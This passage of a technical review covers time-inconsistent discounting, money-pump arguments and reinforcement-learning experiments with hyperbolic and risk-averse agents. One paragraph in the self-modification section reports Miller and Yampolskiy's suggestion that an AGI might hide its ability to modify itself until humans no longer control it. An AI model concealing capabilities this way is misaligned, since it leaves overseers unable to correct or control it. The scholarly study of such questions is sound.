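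Traeger's agent may still give less weight to the future because the future is uncertain. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility every year, the yearly amounts are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of each is 10 times the number of years until it arrives. With β = 0.02 and no discounting, the amount due in 10 years is as good as a sure 9, and the amount due in 50 years is as good as a sure 5. If the agent learns more about the distant future, it gives that future more weight. An exponential discounter's weight on year 50 would stay the same however much it learned.

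The proof assumes a finite planning horizon, since undiscounted totals can be infinite in an endless task. Traeger allows the horizon to move forward with the agent, but a moving horizon can also cause reversals, as it does for the agent that waits for ever-larger offers. A fixed end date avoids these reversals, and so does a real and constant risk of termination, which isn't a pure time preference. An agent that faces such a risk can apply the same β at every step to the total it actually collects, and it has no reason to give up reward for information it can't use.

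## Whether an inconsistent agent can be exploited

An agent that reverses its preferences abandons its original plan. It can also lose money to someone who trades with it at the right moments. Money pumps are thought experiments about such a trader. Each depends on assumptions about what the agent foresees, what the trader knows and how often the two meet.

### Why the baseline agent is safe

An agent that discounts exponentially and maximizes expected utility assigns each prospect a single number, its expected discounted utility, and accepts a trade only if it raises that number. Its preferences can't form a cycle, because a prospect would then need a higher number than itself. A trader can't exploit the agent by waiting, because values measured on day 30 and on day 0 differ only by the factor γ³⁰, so a trade that is a gain on day 30 is also a gain when seen from day 0. Offering trades after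 news arrives doesn't work either. If the agent accepts a trade after a coin lands heads, the trade improves the heads outcome and leaves the tails outcome unchanged, which raises the value of the whole prospect before the toss. A series of accepted trades therefore can't leave the agent with its original holding minus a fee.

On day 0, the patient exponential agent with δ = 0.95 would pay up to 97 cents to swap $100 on day 30 for $110 on day 31. To reverse the swap on day 30, the trader would have to pay the agent at least $4.50, which is worth the same 97 cents to the agent on day 0.

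This agent can still lose through bad luck or to a better-informed trader. Gustafsson excludes losses to better-informed traders from money-pump arguments, since they needn't be a sign of irrationality. He also discusses an endless pump that seems to exploit even this agent. The trader offers a little more money at every step, but an agent that accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a penalty. Each offer looks like a gain on its own. But an agent that expected to accept all the later offers would refuse the first, because accepting it would lead to the penalty. So rationality can't require the agent to accept them all.

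### Two swaps and two fees

Suppose a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 owns a claim to $100 due on day 30. On day 0 it values $110 due on day 31 at 99 cents more than its own claim, so it pays a trader $0.90 to swap. On day 30 it values the $100 at $8.33 more than the $110, so it pays the trader $8 to swap back. Both then hold the claims they started with, but the agent has paid the trader $8.90 in fees.

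The same two swaps work against agents whose reversals come from their attitude to risk. The entropic agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, restarting its calculation at every step, begins with a sure 2 due in four steps. At first it scores the gamble for 10 or nothing 0.139 higher than the sure 2, so it swaps. After the four steps it scores the gamble 1.307 lower, so it swaps back. The agent that judges a prospect by its worst 60 per cent of outcomes begins with a ticket for the gamble if a coin lands heads. Before the toss it prefers to have the sure 3 on heads, but after the coin lands heads it wants the gamble back.

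| Agent | Starts with | First swap | Second swap | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | $100 on day 30 | Pays 0.90 for $110 on day 31 | Pays 8 to undo it | 8.90 |
| Entropic, β = 1, γ = 0.5 | A sure 2 at step 4 | Pays 0.13 for an even chance of 10 | Pays 1.30 to undo it | 1.43 |
| Worst 60 per cent | The gamble on heads | Pays 0.30 for a sure 3 on heads | After heads, pays 3.90 to undo it | 4.20 on heads, 0.30 on tails |

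If the coin lands tails, the last agent makes only one swap, but it has then paid 0.30 for a ticket that is worth nothing either way, so it ends up worse off whichever side comes up.

Gustafsson gives a case with no discounting and no special risk measure. Someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate the independence axiom. The second choice can be split into two stages, with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing at the first and, otherwise, either the sure $1 million or the even chance of $3 million at the second. Before the first stage, the person would pay to swap the sure $1 million for the gamble. If they reach the second stage, they would pay to swap back.

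The trader takes more risk than the table suggests. With fees of $0.90 and $8, the first pump works only if k lies between about 0.196 and 0.222. Smaller fees would catch any agent with k above 0.1, but a trader who misjudges the agent can lose heavily. The patient exponential agent, for example, would pay the $0.90 and refuse to swap back, and the trader would then owe $110 in return for $100.90. The trader also gets only one chance per pair of dates, because after day 31 both sums have been paid.

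Competition from lenders can end the pump altogether. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its own time preferences. On day 30 the trader's second offer gives the agent $92 at once in place of $110 the next day. Any lender who charges less than 19.5 per cent a day can beat that offer. The pump therefore works only if the agent has no access to credit or its rewards cannot be lent. The second condition is easy to meet when the rewards are numbers that the agent's own environment issues.

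### One ticket at two prices

A trader can exploit an agent without waiting if the agent gives the same prospect two values at the same moment. At δ = 0.9, a ticket for a $100 prize in the repeated gamble with a 25 per cent chance per trial is worth $76.90 to an agent that averages the prize's discounted value over the possible waits, and $72.90 to one that discounts the prize by the average wait.

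Suppose an agent uses the first method when told the chance per trial and the second when told the average wait. The trader describes the ticket by its chance and sells it to the agent for $76, then describes the same ticket by its average wait and buys it back for $74. The agent has lost $2, and the trader can repeat the two trades.

Either method is coherent if the agent always uses it. This agent is inconsistent because its valuation depends on how the ticket is described. To be exploited, it must also fail to notice that it has been offered the same ticket twice. An expected-utility agent that remembers the chance per trial won't sell at $74.

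An agent can make this mistake without the trader's help. For example, the agent that discounts exponentially in the odds values a $100 prize that depends on two coin tosses at either $81 or $72.90, depending on how the tosses are grouped. A trader who controls the grouping can sell it the ticket at $80, buy it back at $74, and make $6 a round.

### Cycles from comparing intervals

The re-anchored hyperbolic agent measures every delay from today, so on any given day it has one value for each option and no cycle. Some models of human choice measure delay differently. They discount the later of two rewards back to the date of the earlier one, and the weight depends on the interval between them. Daniel Read proposed in 2001 that people discount a delay more heavily when they consider it in parts. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, write D(r,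 t) for the weight of a reward at date t discounted back to date r, and call discounting subadditive if

$$D(r,s)\,D(s,t)<D(r,t)\qquad\text{for } r<s<t$$

Suppose an agent multiplies the value of the later of two rewards by a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2 × interval), where the interval is the number of days between them. This is a special case of a function that Scholten and Read proposed in 2006. The weight is 1/2 for five days and 1/3 for ten days, but two successive five-day intervals give a combined weight of only 1/4. The agent can have $100 today, $180 in five days or $330 in ten days.

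| Comparison | Measured from | Values | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $180 on day 5 | Today | 100 and 90 | $100 |
| $180 on day 5 or $330 on day 10 | Day 5 | 180 and 165 | $180 |
| $330 on day 10 or $100 today | Today | 110 and 100 | $330 |

This is a true preference cycle, and the agent holds all three preferences today. If it owns the $100, it will pay $9 to swap it for the $330, exchange that for the $180 without a fee, and then pay $9 to get the $100 back. The trader can repeat this the same day, taking $18 each round, until the agent runs out of money.

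A trader who wants a fee for the middle exchange has to collect it on day 5. If the trader asked for even a cent today, the agent would have to compare everything from today, when the $330 is worth 110 and the $180 is worth only 90, and it would refuse.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami make a similar cycle from payoffs of 1 now, 2 next period and 3 in two periods. They interpret it as a shift in the date from which the agent measures, and say the intransitivity is only apparent, because the agent ranks options without a cycle from any one date. Efe Ok and Yusufcan Masatlioglu, who used a similar example in 2007, built a theory in which the preferences really are intransitive. A trader can ignore this dispute, since the agent makes the same exchanges on either reading.

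al-Nowaihi and Dhami also explain why the usual discount functions can't produce a cycle. If weights over successive intervals multiply to give the weight over the whole interval, the agent can discount everything back to one date and rank it there. This holds for hyperbolic weights too if they stay anchored to a fixed start. The agent that updates on its own survival, for example, gives the second five days a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. It values the $330 at 220 on day 5, more than the $180, and so it ranks the $330 first in every comparison. How often people discount subadditively is unclear, since Scholten and Read later reported evidence of both subadditivity and its opposite.

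### What foresight prevents

So far the agents have accepted each offer without considering later ones. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent that owns the $100 would refuse the first swap. It predicts that it would pay $8 on day 30 to undo the swap, so paying the $0.90 would gain it nothing.

An agent that foresees its own choices can still lose money, though. Suppose this agent owns the $110 instead and knows that the trader will offer the $8 swap on day 30. It expects to accept and end up with $92 on day 30, which is worth 13.1 today, while the $110 is worth 15.3. It would therefore pay the trader up to $2.13 today for a lock that prevents the swap, even though it could keep the $110 for free by refusing the swap on day 30. People also make commitments to control their later choices. In an example from Miller and Yampolskiy, someone who keeps putting off cleaning their room promises a roommate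 $1,000 if it isn't clean by tomorrow.

An agent with cyclic preferences can also use foresight to escape the simplest pump. If it knows that it would pay to return from the $180 to the $100, it will stop at the $330. But philosophers have designed pumps that foresight doesn't stop. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the trader succeeds by persisting. In Gustafsson's version, the trader repeats an offer that the agent has refused, up to three offers in all. Gustafsson worries that the agent in this version has to trust itself to choose rationally later even after it has chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by using a decision in which each choice that foresight recommends ends the game.

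Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump has this form, and it works with the $100, $180 and $330. The agent owns the $100, and the trader announces three offers in advance. The agent can first pay $9 to keep the $100 and end the trading. If it refuses, it can take the $180 and end the trading. If it refuses that too, it can take the $330 or keep the $100.

Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take the $330 at the last offer, since it prefers that to the $100. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between the $180 and the $330, and would take the $180. So at the first offer, it is choosing between the $180, worth 90 today, and the $100 less a $9 fee, worth 91, and it pays the fee. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the full $100.

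One could object that the agent does nothing wrong by paying, because it can't make its later self refuse. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is rational given the agent's preferences. He argues against the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents the agent from securing the free option. If a small, uniform bonus wouldn't change any of these preferences, he can extend the pump until the agent pays more than $1 million.

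Gustafsson's arguments assume that preferences stay constant throughout the trades, so they apply to cycles but not directly to reversals over time. This difference affects whether the agent should be judged irrational. If one person prefers the $110 and their heir prefers the $100, a trader who deals with each in turn can make the same $8.90, though neither the person nor the heir has made a mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy similarly defend agents with time-inconsistent preferences, arguing that disagreeing with a past or future self is no more irrational than disagreeing with another person. The designer of an artificial agent has less reason to accept this defence, because the designer bears the losses of both selves.

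*Money Pump with Foresight* also questions whether an exploitable agent must be irrational. It compares the pump to a series of bets against someone whose present beliefs don't match the beliefs they expect to have later. Like the pump, these bets work only if the person offering them is persistent.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent could also avoid exploitation by making a plan and following it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. The economist Mark Machina made a related argument in 1989 about agents that violate expected utility theory. He described a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. She doesn't toss again after seeing the result, because the losing child has had a fair chance. In Machina's view, risks that an agent has already borne can still matter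 to its choice. The precommitted agent that judges a plan by its worst 60 per cent of outcomes behaves this way. After heads, it still takes into account the outcome it might have had after tails, so it keeps the sure 3 and refuses the second swap.

The opposing principle is that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Peter Hammond used it in 1988 to defend the independence axiom, and Gustafsson's money pumps also rely on it. To defend the principle, Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent with cyclic preferences does when it has refused the first two offers and can swap its $100 for the $330, and he considers six answers.

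If the agent keeps the $100 while still preferring the $330, it acts against its own preference, which Gustafsson counts as irrational. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it escaped by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to show were irrational. If adopting the plan made the swap impossible, the agent had an extra option at the start, and the trader can choose a case in which that option is missing or costs too much. The agent might have a higher-order preference for being steadfast, but then that preference should already count when it ranks its options. It might value sticking to the plan as part of the outcome, but Gustafsson replies that the reasons for the plan are gone by the last offer, and that caring about the plan for its own sake is like caring about a sunk cost. Finally, the agent might follow its plan unless it prefers not to, but that doesn't help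 here because it does prefer the $330.

These replies are strong against an agent with a preference cycle, but they mostly don't apply to one that discounts hyperbolically but has precommitted. The precommitted agent keeps the discount weights it had on day 0, so on day 30 it still prefers the $110 and can refuse the trader's $8 swap without acting against its current preferences. Keeping the day-0 weights doesn't help the agent with the cycle, because its preferences already conflict on day 0.

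A precommitted agent has a different weakness. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, warn that its initial plan can become a poor one if events depart from what it anticipated, especially over a long horizon. They prefer an agent that can revise its plan and that accounts for its later disagreement with that plan. The warning applies only to unforeseen events, since a full policy already covers the rest.

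An agent could protect itself more crudely by refusing every trade, or only trades that would complete a pump. If it refuses every trade, it loses good ones too. To refuse only the last step of a pump, it has to recognise that step.

### What coherence arguments establish

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to predict what advanced agents will be like. They claim that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or else risk choosing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers conclude that a very capable agent will maximise expected utility, because it wouldn't choose a dominated strategy.

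In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent's choices fit expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, and doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about losing bets, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments conclude that agents who violate the axioms can lose, but they rely on assumptions that could be false.

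Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. The agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But its preferences don't require either swap, and it can follow the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this rule protects it from every money pump aimed at such gaps and never makes it act against a preference.

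Gustafsson objects that once the agent holds the album, its reason for following the rule is gone, so breaking the rule wouldn't be irrational. That may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what advanced agents will do, and an agent that can protect itself without giving anything up has a good reason to do so. Gustafsson also assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, so Thornley's objection to the argument for completeness weakens those arguments too.

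The rule helps less when an agent's preferences form a cycle. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that has turned down the $180 may not take the $330, because it likes the $330 less than the $180. It must keep the $100, even though it prefers the $330. The rule saves the agent $9 but makes it act against its preference, a conflict that can arise only because its strict preferences aren't transitive. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, so Thornley's criticism doesn't apply to it.

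The baseline agent gives every prospect a number, so its preferences are complete and it can't be money-pumped, whatever the outcome of this debate. The disputed claim is the converse, that every agent safe from money pumps must maximise expected utility.

### Which self would repair the inconsistency

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains why with a preference cycle. An agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles and waste its energy. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but an agent that can inspect its own program can look for every possible weakness and has an incentive to remove them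 all if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

An incentive to remove a cycle doesn't determine how the agent removes it. The agent choosing between $100 today, $180 on day 5 and $330 on day 10 could measure every delay from today, which gives values of 100, 90 and 110 and ranks the $330 first. Or it could discount one five-day interval at a time, which gives 100, 90 and 82.5 and ranks the $330 last. Both methods remove today's cycle, but only the second, which is exponential over these intervals, would keep the agent consistent if it measured delays from day 5 instead.

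Omohundro also expects agents to protect their utility functions from change, with a few exceptions, such as adding a preference for retaliation to deter an attacker. For a re-anchored hyperbolic agent, such protection could mean either preserving its formula, 1/(1 + kt) from the present moment, and continuing to reverse its preferences, or preserving today's ranking of future events, which requires changing the formula.

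Miller and Yampolskiy work out the second possibility. An agent with weights 1/(1 + t) rewrites them as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the rewriting, so it continues to judge every date as it did when it modified itself. With k = 0.2, the corresponding weight is 1/(1 + 0.2(t + m)). An agent that modifies itself on day 0 behaves like a precommitted one, so it waits for the $110 and the trader can't sell it the second swap.

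The result depends on when the agent modifies itself. On day 28 it values the $100 at 71.4 and the $110 at 68.8, so modifying itself then would lock in the preference for the $100. Before day 25 it would lock in the preference for the $110. Consistency doesn't favor either self's preference, so the self that acts first decides. A naive agent wouldn't modify itself on day 0, because it expects its later selves to follow the plan anyway.

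The change also affects how the agent behaves long afterwards. An unmodified agent with k = 0.2 always gives a reward due tomorrow 17 per cent less weight than one due today. On day 1,000, an agent that locked its weights on day 0 gives tomorrow's reward only 0.1 per cent less weight than today's. It is almost indifferent to a day's delay because it still uses the weights it set on day 0, when a one-day delay so far ahead made little difference to it.

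Miller and Yampolskiy think that an advanced agent whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But counting possible functions is weak evidence of which ones a training process would produce, and the argument assumes that the agent re-anchors its weights. Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an inconsistent agent might not make itself consistent. The change might damage its other goals, or the agent might find it easier to bind its later self, for instance by reducing that self's intelligence or the information it receives. It might hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it. It might also delay the change because other opportunities were more urgent, or lack a reliable measure of elapsed time if it expected to travel near the speed of light.

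Or the agent's creators might have prevented it from changing its utility function, to keep the goals they gave it. That would also preserve any inconsistency in its discounting, so a designer who uses this safeguard has to choose a consistent discount function at the start.

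## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning agents

Temporal-difference learning, the usual method for training agents, does not carry over directly to hyperbolic discounting. It moves the agent's estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times its estimate for the next state. This works for exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting no single factor links each estimate to the next.

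### Many discount factors at once

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got round this by building the hyperbola out of exponentials. With k = 1, the plain average of γ^t over all factors between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t). With other values of k, some factors count more than others:

$$\frac{1}{1+kt}=\int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma,\qquad w(\gamma)=\frac{1}{k}\,\gamma^{1/k-1}$$

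The group whose members discounted at 0.9 and 0.5 had a roughly hyperbolic discount curve overall for the same reason. In practice, the agent uses a short list of discount factors. One neural network learns a value for each action under each factor, using the ordinary update rule. For each action, the agent adds up these values with fixed weights, and it picks the action with the highest total.

Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic discounting with Sozou's argument about an unknown hazard rate, so they see discounting as a way to prepare an agent for dangers it never met in training. In their test environment, Pathworld, longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to an uncertain risk for more steps. They also found that learning values over many horizons often improved Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, on Atari video games. This improvement was unrelated to hyperbolic discounting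 and came from the useful extra training that the additional predictions gave the network.

The weights in the sum never change, so the agent treats every moment as day 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* objects that this makes the policy static, whereas the best policy for a hyperbolic objective depends on how much time has passed. Suppose someone offers the agent $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and k = 0.2. The static agent takes the $100 whenever the offer comes, since 110/1.2 is only 91.7. To maximise the hyperbolic total as measured from day 0, an agent should take the $100 if the offer comes before day 5 and wait for the $110 if it comes later. (On day 5 the two are worth exactly 50 each.) The agent needs a clock to tell these cases apart, and its values need a time index:

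$$Q_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\frac{d(t+1)}{d(t)}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at step t, and s′ is the next state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* solves a continuous-time version of this equation. It trains a neural network, which takes the state and time as inputs, to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen states and times. The method requires a model of how the environment behaves.

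Critics of the static policy say that it can't reproduce preference reversals, by which they mean taking the $100 when the offer comes early and the $110 when it comes late. This use of the term is confusing, because a precommitted agent shows that pattern without ever changing its ranking of two dated sums. The static agent does change its ranking, because it re-anchors its discounting, and this is what "preference reversal" usually means.

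### Training a sophisticated agent

Lesmana and Pun point out that nobody has established in what sense, if any, the policy learned by such a mixture is optimal. They instead train a sophisticated agent, whose policy is an equilibrium between its successive selves. Their method covers a wide range of objectives over a finite horizon, including hyperbolic discounting and the mean-variance objective from finance, which scores a plan by its average final wealth minus a multiple of the variance.

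A mean-variance agent can reverse its plan. Suppose it scores each plan by the average payoff minus 0.2 times the variance. A fair coin pays nothing on tails, and on heads the agent can choose either 10 or 4. Before the toss, the plan to take 10 has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 0. The plan to take 4 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores 1.2. The agent therefore plans to take 4, giving up 6 units on heads for nothing in return. Once the coin lands heads, no variance is left and the agent switches to 10. A precommitted agent would still take 4, which few designers would want.

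The example also shows why ordinary training methods fail here. They rely on a theorem that improving the agent's later choices can't make its earlier position worse. Switching to 10 after heads raises the value at that point from 4 to 10, but lowers the value before the toss from 1.2 to 0. Matthew Sobel published a counterexample in 1982 showing that the theorem doesn't extend to variance-related objectives.

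Lesmana and Pun's replacement, backward policy iteration, improves the policy by working backwards from the last step, and repeats this until the policy stops changing. Its measure of progress gives improvements at later steps priority over any changes at earlier ones. Lesmana and Pun prove that the policy never gets worse by this measure and that the procedure converges to an equilibrium.

At each step, the algorithm has to convert the later self's values into the earlier self's values. If the agent will take the 10, the values after the toss are 10 and 0, which average 5, but the plan is worth 0 before the toss. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate record of expected final wealth in each state and uses it to calculate the correction. It subtracts 0.2 × (50 − 25) = 5, where 50 is the average of the squares of 10 and 0, and 25 is the square of their average. Objectives that re-anchor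 their discounting require many more records, because the algorithm has to track how each earlier self would value each later reward.

That quickly becomes unmanageable, so Lesmana and Pun derived two versions that learn from simulated experience, one resembling Q-learning and the other an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside its value estimates. They tested the approach on a portfolio problem with a mean-variance objective and measured, among other things, whether training converges. Such a test helps assess the algorithm's reliability but can't show whether a designer should want an equilibrium agent or a precommitted one.

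### A clock and a running total

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, choose precommitment. Their agent keeps the objective it had at the start, for any discount function that never rises and for a broad family of risk measures that includes CVaR and the entropic measure. To do this it needs two additions to its state, the elapsed time and a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock:

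$$C_t=\frac{1}{d(t)}\Big(C_0+\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}d(j)\,R_{j+1}\Big),\qquad C_0+G_0=d(t)\,(C_t+G_t)$$

G_t is the discounted total of the remaining rewards, measured from step t. Suppose the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, starts with no stock and receives 6 at each of steps 0 and 1. With weights of 1 and 1/2, these rewards contribute 9 to the original total. The weight at step 2 is 1/3, so the stock is 9 ÷ 1/3 = 27. If the remaining rewards are worth 12 measured from step 2, the original total is (27 + 12)/3 = 13. The agent can therefore score the whole episode by its original standard at any point, using only the time, the stock and its predictions.

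A risk-averse agent needs to predict more than the average outcome, so the network learns 200 quantiles of the total future reward for each action. The starting stock C_0 corresponds to the target in the CVaR formula, with its sign reversed. The agent tries a grid of values for C_0 and uses the best one. Moghimi and colleagues prove that working backwards from a known final step gives the optimal policy, and that the loss from errors in the learned distributions and gaps in the grid is bounded.

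### Six attitudes and six targets

A small exact example shows how much the two kinds of preference interact. An agent starts in the corner of an 8 × 8 grid and must move up or right at each step. Six targets lie on the diagonal, and reaching one ends the episode, so the agent's only decision is which target to head for.

| Target | Payoffs (equally likely) | Exponential weight, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 1 |
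|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 0.512 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 0.328 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 20 for certain | 0.210 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 0.086 | 0.083 |

Moghimi and colleagues combine the two discount functions with three attitudes to risk, and each of the six combinations has a different best target:

| Attitude to risk | Best target, exponential (score) | Best target, hyperbolic (score) |
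|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 2 (17.92) | 1 (10.00) |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 3 (4.65) | 5 (3.23) |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | 4 (4.19) | 6 (2.79) |

Hyperbolic discounting shifts the risk-neutral agent towards nearer targets and both risk-averse agents towards farther ones. The hyperbolic weight falls by more than a fifth at each of the first three steps, by exactly a fifth at the fourth, and by less after that, while the exponential weight falls by a fifth at every step. The hyperbolic agent is therefore less patient than the exponential agent when comparing near targets and more patient when comparing far ones.

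The risk-neutral agent compares near targets 1 and 2, which give average rewards of 20 and 35. Target 2 is better only if its discount weight is more than 20/35, or about 0.57, of target 1's. This ratio is 0.64 with exponential discounting, so target 2 is better, and 0.50 with hyperbolic discounting, so target 1 is better.

The risk-averse agents avoid both, because each has an even chance of a payoff of zero. Under the entropic measure, such a gamble is worth at most (ln 2)/β, however large the prize, which is 1.39 for β = 0.5 and 0.46 for β = 1.5. These agents' choices therefore depend mainly on the worse payoff. With β = 0.5, the choice is between target 3, with a worse payoff of 10, and target 5, with a worse payoff of 20. The doubled payoff makes up for the longer journey if the discount weight falls by less than half on the way. The weight falls to 0.41 of its earlier level under exponential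 discounting, which favours target 3, and to 0.60 under hyperbolic discounting, which favours target 5. With β = 1.5, the choice is between a sure 20 at target 4 and a worse payoff of 30 at target 6. Under exponential discounting these are worth 4.19 and 2.58. Under hyperbolic discounting both are worth 2.5, and the chance of 40 makes target 6 the better option.

These scores are for plans made at the start, and an agent that doesn't track elapsed time may not stick to them. For example, the agent with β = 0.5 and exponential discounting sets off for target 3. If it recalculates from scratch after two moves, it scores target 3 at 6.51 and target 4, which has a sure payoff, at 6.55, so it switches to target 4.

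CVaR causes a different problem because it can create ties between targets. Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes values targets 4 and 6 at exactly 2.5 each. An exact planner can pick either, but a learning agent gets no signal to distinguish them. Moghimi and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by adding a small share of the average over all outcomes to the objective.

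### Two financial goals

In their first learning experiment, an agent invests an initial 100 in one of 15 portfolios, ranging from mostly bonds to mostly shares. Halfway through it can pay 100 for an early goal, and at the end it can pay 150 for a late one. The task has either 10 or 30 periods, with returns scaled down in the longer version so that total growth stays comparable. When the two goals have equal utility, agents buy the early goal whenever they can afford it. The discount function makes a difference when the late goal is worth 2,000 and the early one 1,000. For risk-neutral agents, the chances of achieving the early and late goals, averaged over three training runs, were:

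| Discounting per period | 10 periods: early / late | 30 periods: early / late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% / 77.2% | 22.8% / 73.7% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 25.7% / 73.5% | 27.5% / 69.8% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 28.3% / 73.7% | 43.8% / 58.7% |

The experiment doesn't support the conclusion Moghimi and colleagues draw from the last row, that exponential discounting can't capture preference reversals. Rewards can arrive on only two dates, so the best policy for a risk-neutral agent with a fixed objective depends only on the ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier one's. In the 30-period task, that ratio is 0.70 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.86 for the exponential one. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9765 would also have a ratio of 0.70, and so the same best policy. The hyperbolic agent bought the early goal more often because its settings made it more impatient between these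 two dates. The experiment would need a third date to separate the effect of the curve's shape from that of impatience.

Agents that judged a plan by its worst tenth of outcomes nearly always went for the early goal. In the 10-period task they achieved it 98.6 per cent of the time without discounting and 97.7 per cent with hyperbolic discounting, even though the late goal was worth twice as much. Discounting had little effect because these agents were so risk-averse. The risk-neutral agents missed the late goal in about a quarter of episodes, so the worst tenth of outcomes for a plan that relies on it consists mostly of failures.

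Without discounting, the same kind of agent achieved the early goal only 88.9 per cent of the time in the 30-period task. It should have done about as well as in the shorter task, since it could have held each portfolio for three periods at a time. Results also varied widely between the three runs. The shortfall therefore probably comes from imperfect learning and is weak evidence about the agent's preferences.

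### Fifty Atari games

The larger test compares a precommitted hyperbolic agent with a static one modelled on Fedus and colleagues. Both are risk-neutral, use k = 0.05 and learn values under ten discount factors. The static agent always combines the ten values with the same weights. At time t, the precommitted agent multiplies the weight for each discount factor γ by γ^t and rescales the weights, so factors close to 1 gradually count for more. Moghimi and colleagues trained both agents on 50 games for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three random seeds per game. The precommitted agent scored higher in 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.89 per cent and a median gain of 18.14 per cent.

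An appendix adds three more comparisons:

| Precommitted agent compared with | Does the other agent have a clock? | Games in which the precommitted agent is better | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static hyperbolic agent | No | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Static hyperbolic agent with a clock | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Exponential agent, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten factors learned, acting on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

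Giving the static agent a clock removes more than half of the median gain and lowers the mean gain to 15.73 per cent, so much of the original advantage seems to come from knowing the time. Moghimi and colleagues attribute the remainder to time consistency, but the precommitted agent also becomes more patient during a game, while the static agent does not. With k = 0.05, the precommitted agent multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.95 for the first step of delay at the start of a game, and by about 0.99 once it has played 100 steps.

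The approximation makes this difference larger. With the published settings, about a third of the starting weight falls on a discount factor of zero, which counts only the immediate reward. The precommitted agent drops that component after its first step, while the static agent keeps it throughout the game. Ten discount factors were enough to recover the right target in all three hyperbolic cases of the grid example, but they approximate the discounting only roughly over the first few steps.

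The agent that acts on the largest discount factor is patient from the start and also loses to the precommitted agent, but it has no clock. The most informative comparison, with a patient exponential agent that has a clock, is missing. The 51.3 per cent gain over the ordinary exponential agent is even harder to interpret, because learning ten sets of values helps by itself. The agent that acts on the largest factor also learned ten sets, and it beat the ordinary agent in 30 games, with a median gain of 9.6 per cent.

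The score in all these comparisons is the total of the game's clipped rewards, apparently without discounting, which was not the objective of either hyperbolic agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that precommitment helps a hyperbolic agent play Atari games than that it helps the agent achieve its own objective. With three seeds per game, results for single games are noisy, though an advantage in 39 of 50 games is unlikely to be chance.

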